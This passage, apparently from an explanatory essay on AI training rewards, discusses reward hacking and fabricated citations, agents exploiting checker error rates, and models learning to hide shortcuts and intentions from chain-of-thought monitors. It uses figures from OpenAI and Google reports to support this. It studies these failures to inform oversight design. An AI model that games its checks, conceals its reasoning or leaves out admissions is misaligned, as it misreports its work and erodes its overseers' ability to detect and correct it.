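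Naboulsi also built a simple judge that used only the surface features of citations, not whether they existed. In a model family it hadn't seen, it picked the final version's answers over the base model's in 86% of pairs, mainly because they contained more citations. Using such a judge as a training reward would therefore reward invented sources. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may result from reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi didn't change any reward during training, so the study can't prove this.

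Looking up citations in academic and legal databases matched the verdict of a blind human check for only 46% of a sample, so Naboulsi added an AI judge that could search the web. Re-deriving an observation is much easier than checking a citation, because the checker searches only the stored output rather than everything ever published.

### Learning to satisfy the checker

An agent in training learns what the checker accepts, and this can differ from the truth. If a checker wrongly accepts a share *e* of false claims, the confidence at which stating a claim starts to pay falls from 80% to

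(4 − 5*e*) / (5 − 5*e*).

FaithDetector missed about 13% of unfaithful claims, which would lower the threshold to 77%. A plain text search would be far worse. In one of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, such a search found a match for 87% of the unsupported numbers. With the same reward, an unsupported number would then earn, on average,

0.87 × 1 − 0.13 × 4 = +0.35.

The agent would do better by guessing than by admitting a gap, and training would make it guess more. Training can also increase *e*, because it rewards the agent whenever the agent happens to make a kind of false claim that the checker misses. The extra orders in Kezendirane's experiment are an obvious candidate, since neither rule covers them.

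Developers have seen this happen when they trained on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, one model read another's reasoning to look for cheating on coding tasks. This worked much better than looking at actions and outputs alone. Including the monitor's verdict in the reward helped when the training pressure was light. According to thezvi's post *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models under enough pressure learned to hide their intentions in the reasoning. The post argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the signal they use to catch misbehaviour.

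Google reported a similar case in October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, set out the company's approach to its new model. A small training run, separate from any released model, had accidentally penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*:

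| | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the features of the solutions, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

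Rewards on final reports need not fail in the same way. The penalty in Google's run applied to what the model wrote about its shortcuts, so the model could avoid it by writing something else. A reward based on the record is harder to game. An agent that reports seven failures when the file has 19 loses points however it phrases the claim, and one that leaves out the number loses a point because the number is on the list. The developer also doesn't have to score the reasoning. Training on reports might still change the reasoning indirectly, since the same model writes both, but Google's figures don't measure this.

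Google's run suggests that developers should be careful about penalising admissions. If an agent loses points for writing "This is the best of 20 runs," the easiest way for it to avoid the penalty next time is to leave the sentence out, and the overseer would then know less. A developer who wants to discourage selective reporting should base the penalty on the list of runs in the record, and should score an agent that admits to the 20 runs higher than one that conceals them. OpenAI's confessions follow the same principle by rewarding honesty separately from the answer.

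Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own words may also become more important. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

thezvi's rule is hard to apply strictly to re-derivation, because the reward described above trains on the same kind of check that the overseer later uses. A developer could compromise by using fixed parsers in training and keeping the human test, with its planted errors and honest failures, entirely out of it. If the share of claims that pass the parsers rises from 80% to 95% while the people in the human test still confirm only 80%, the agent has probably learned something about the parsers. The developer should then repair the parsers and resist the temptation to add the human test to the reward, which would leave nothing independent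 to measure the next version with.
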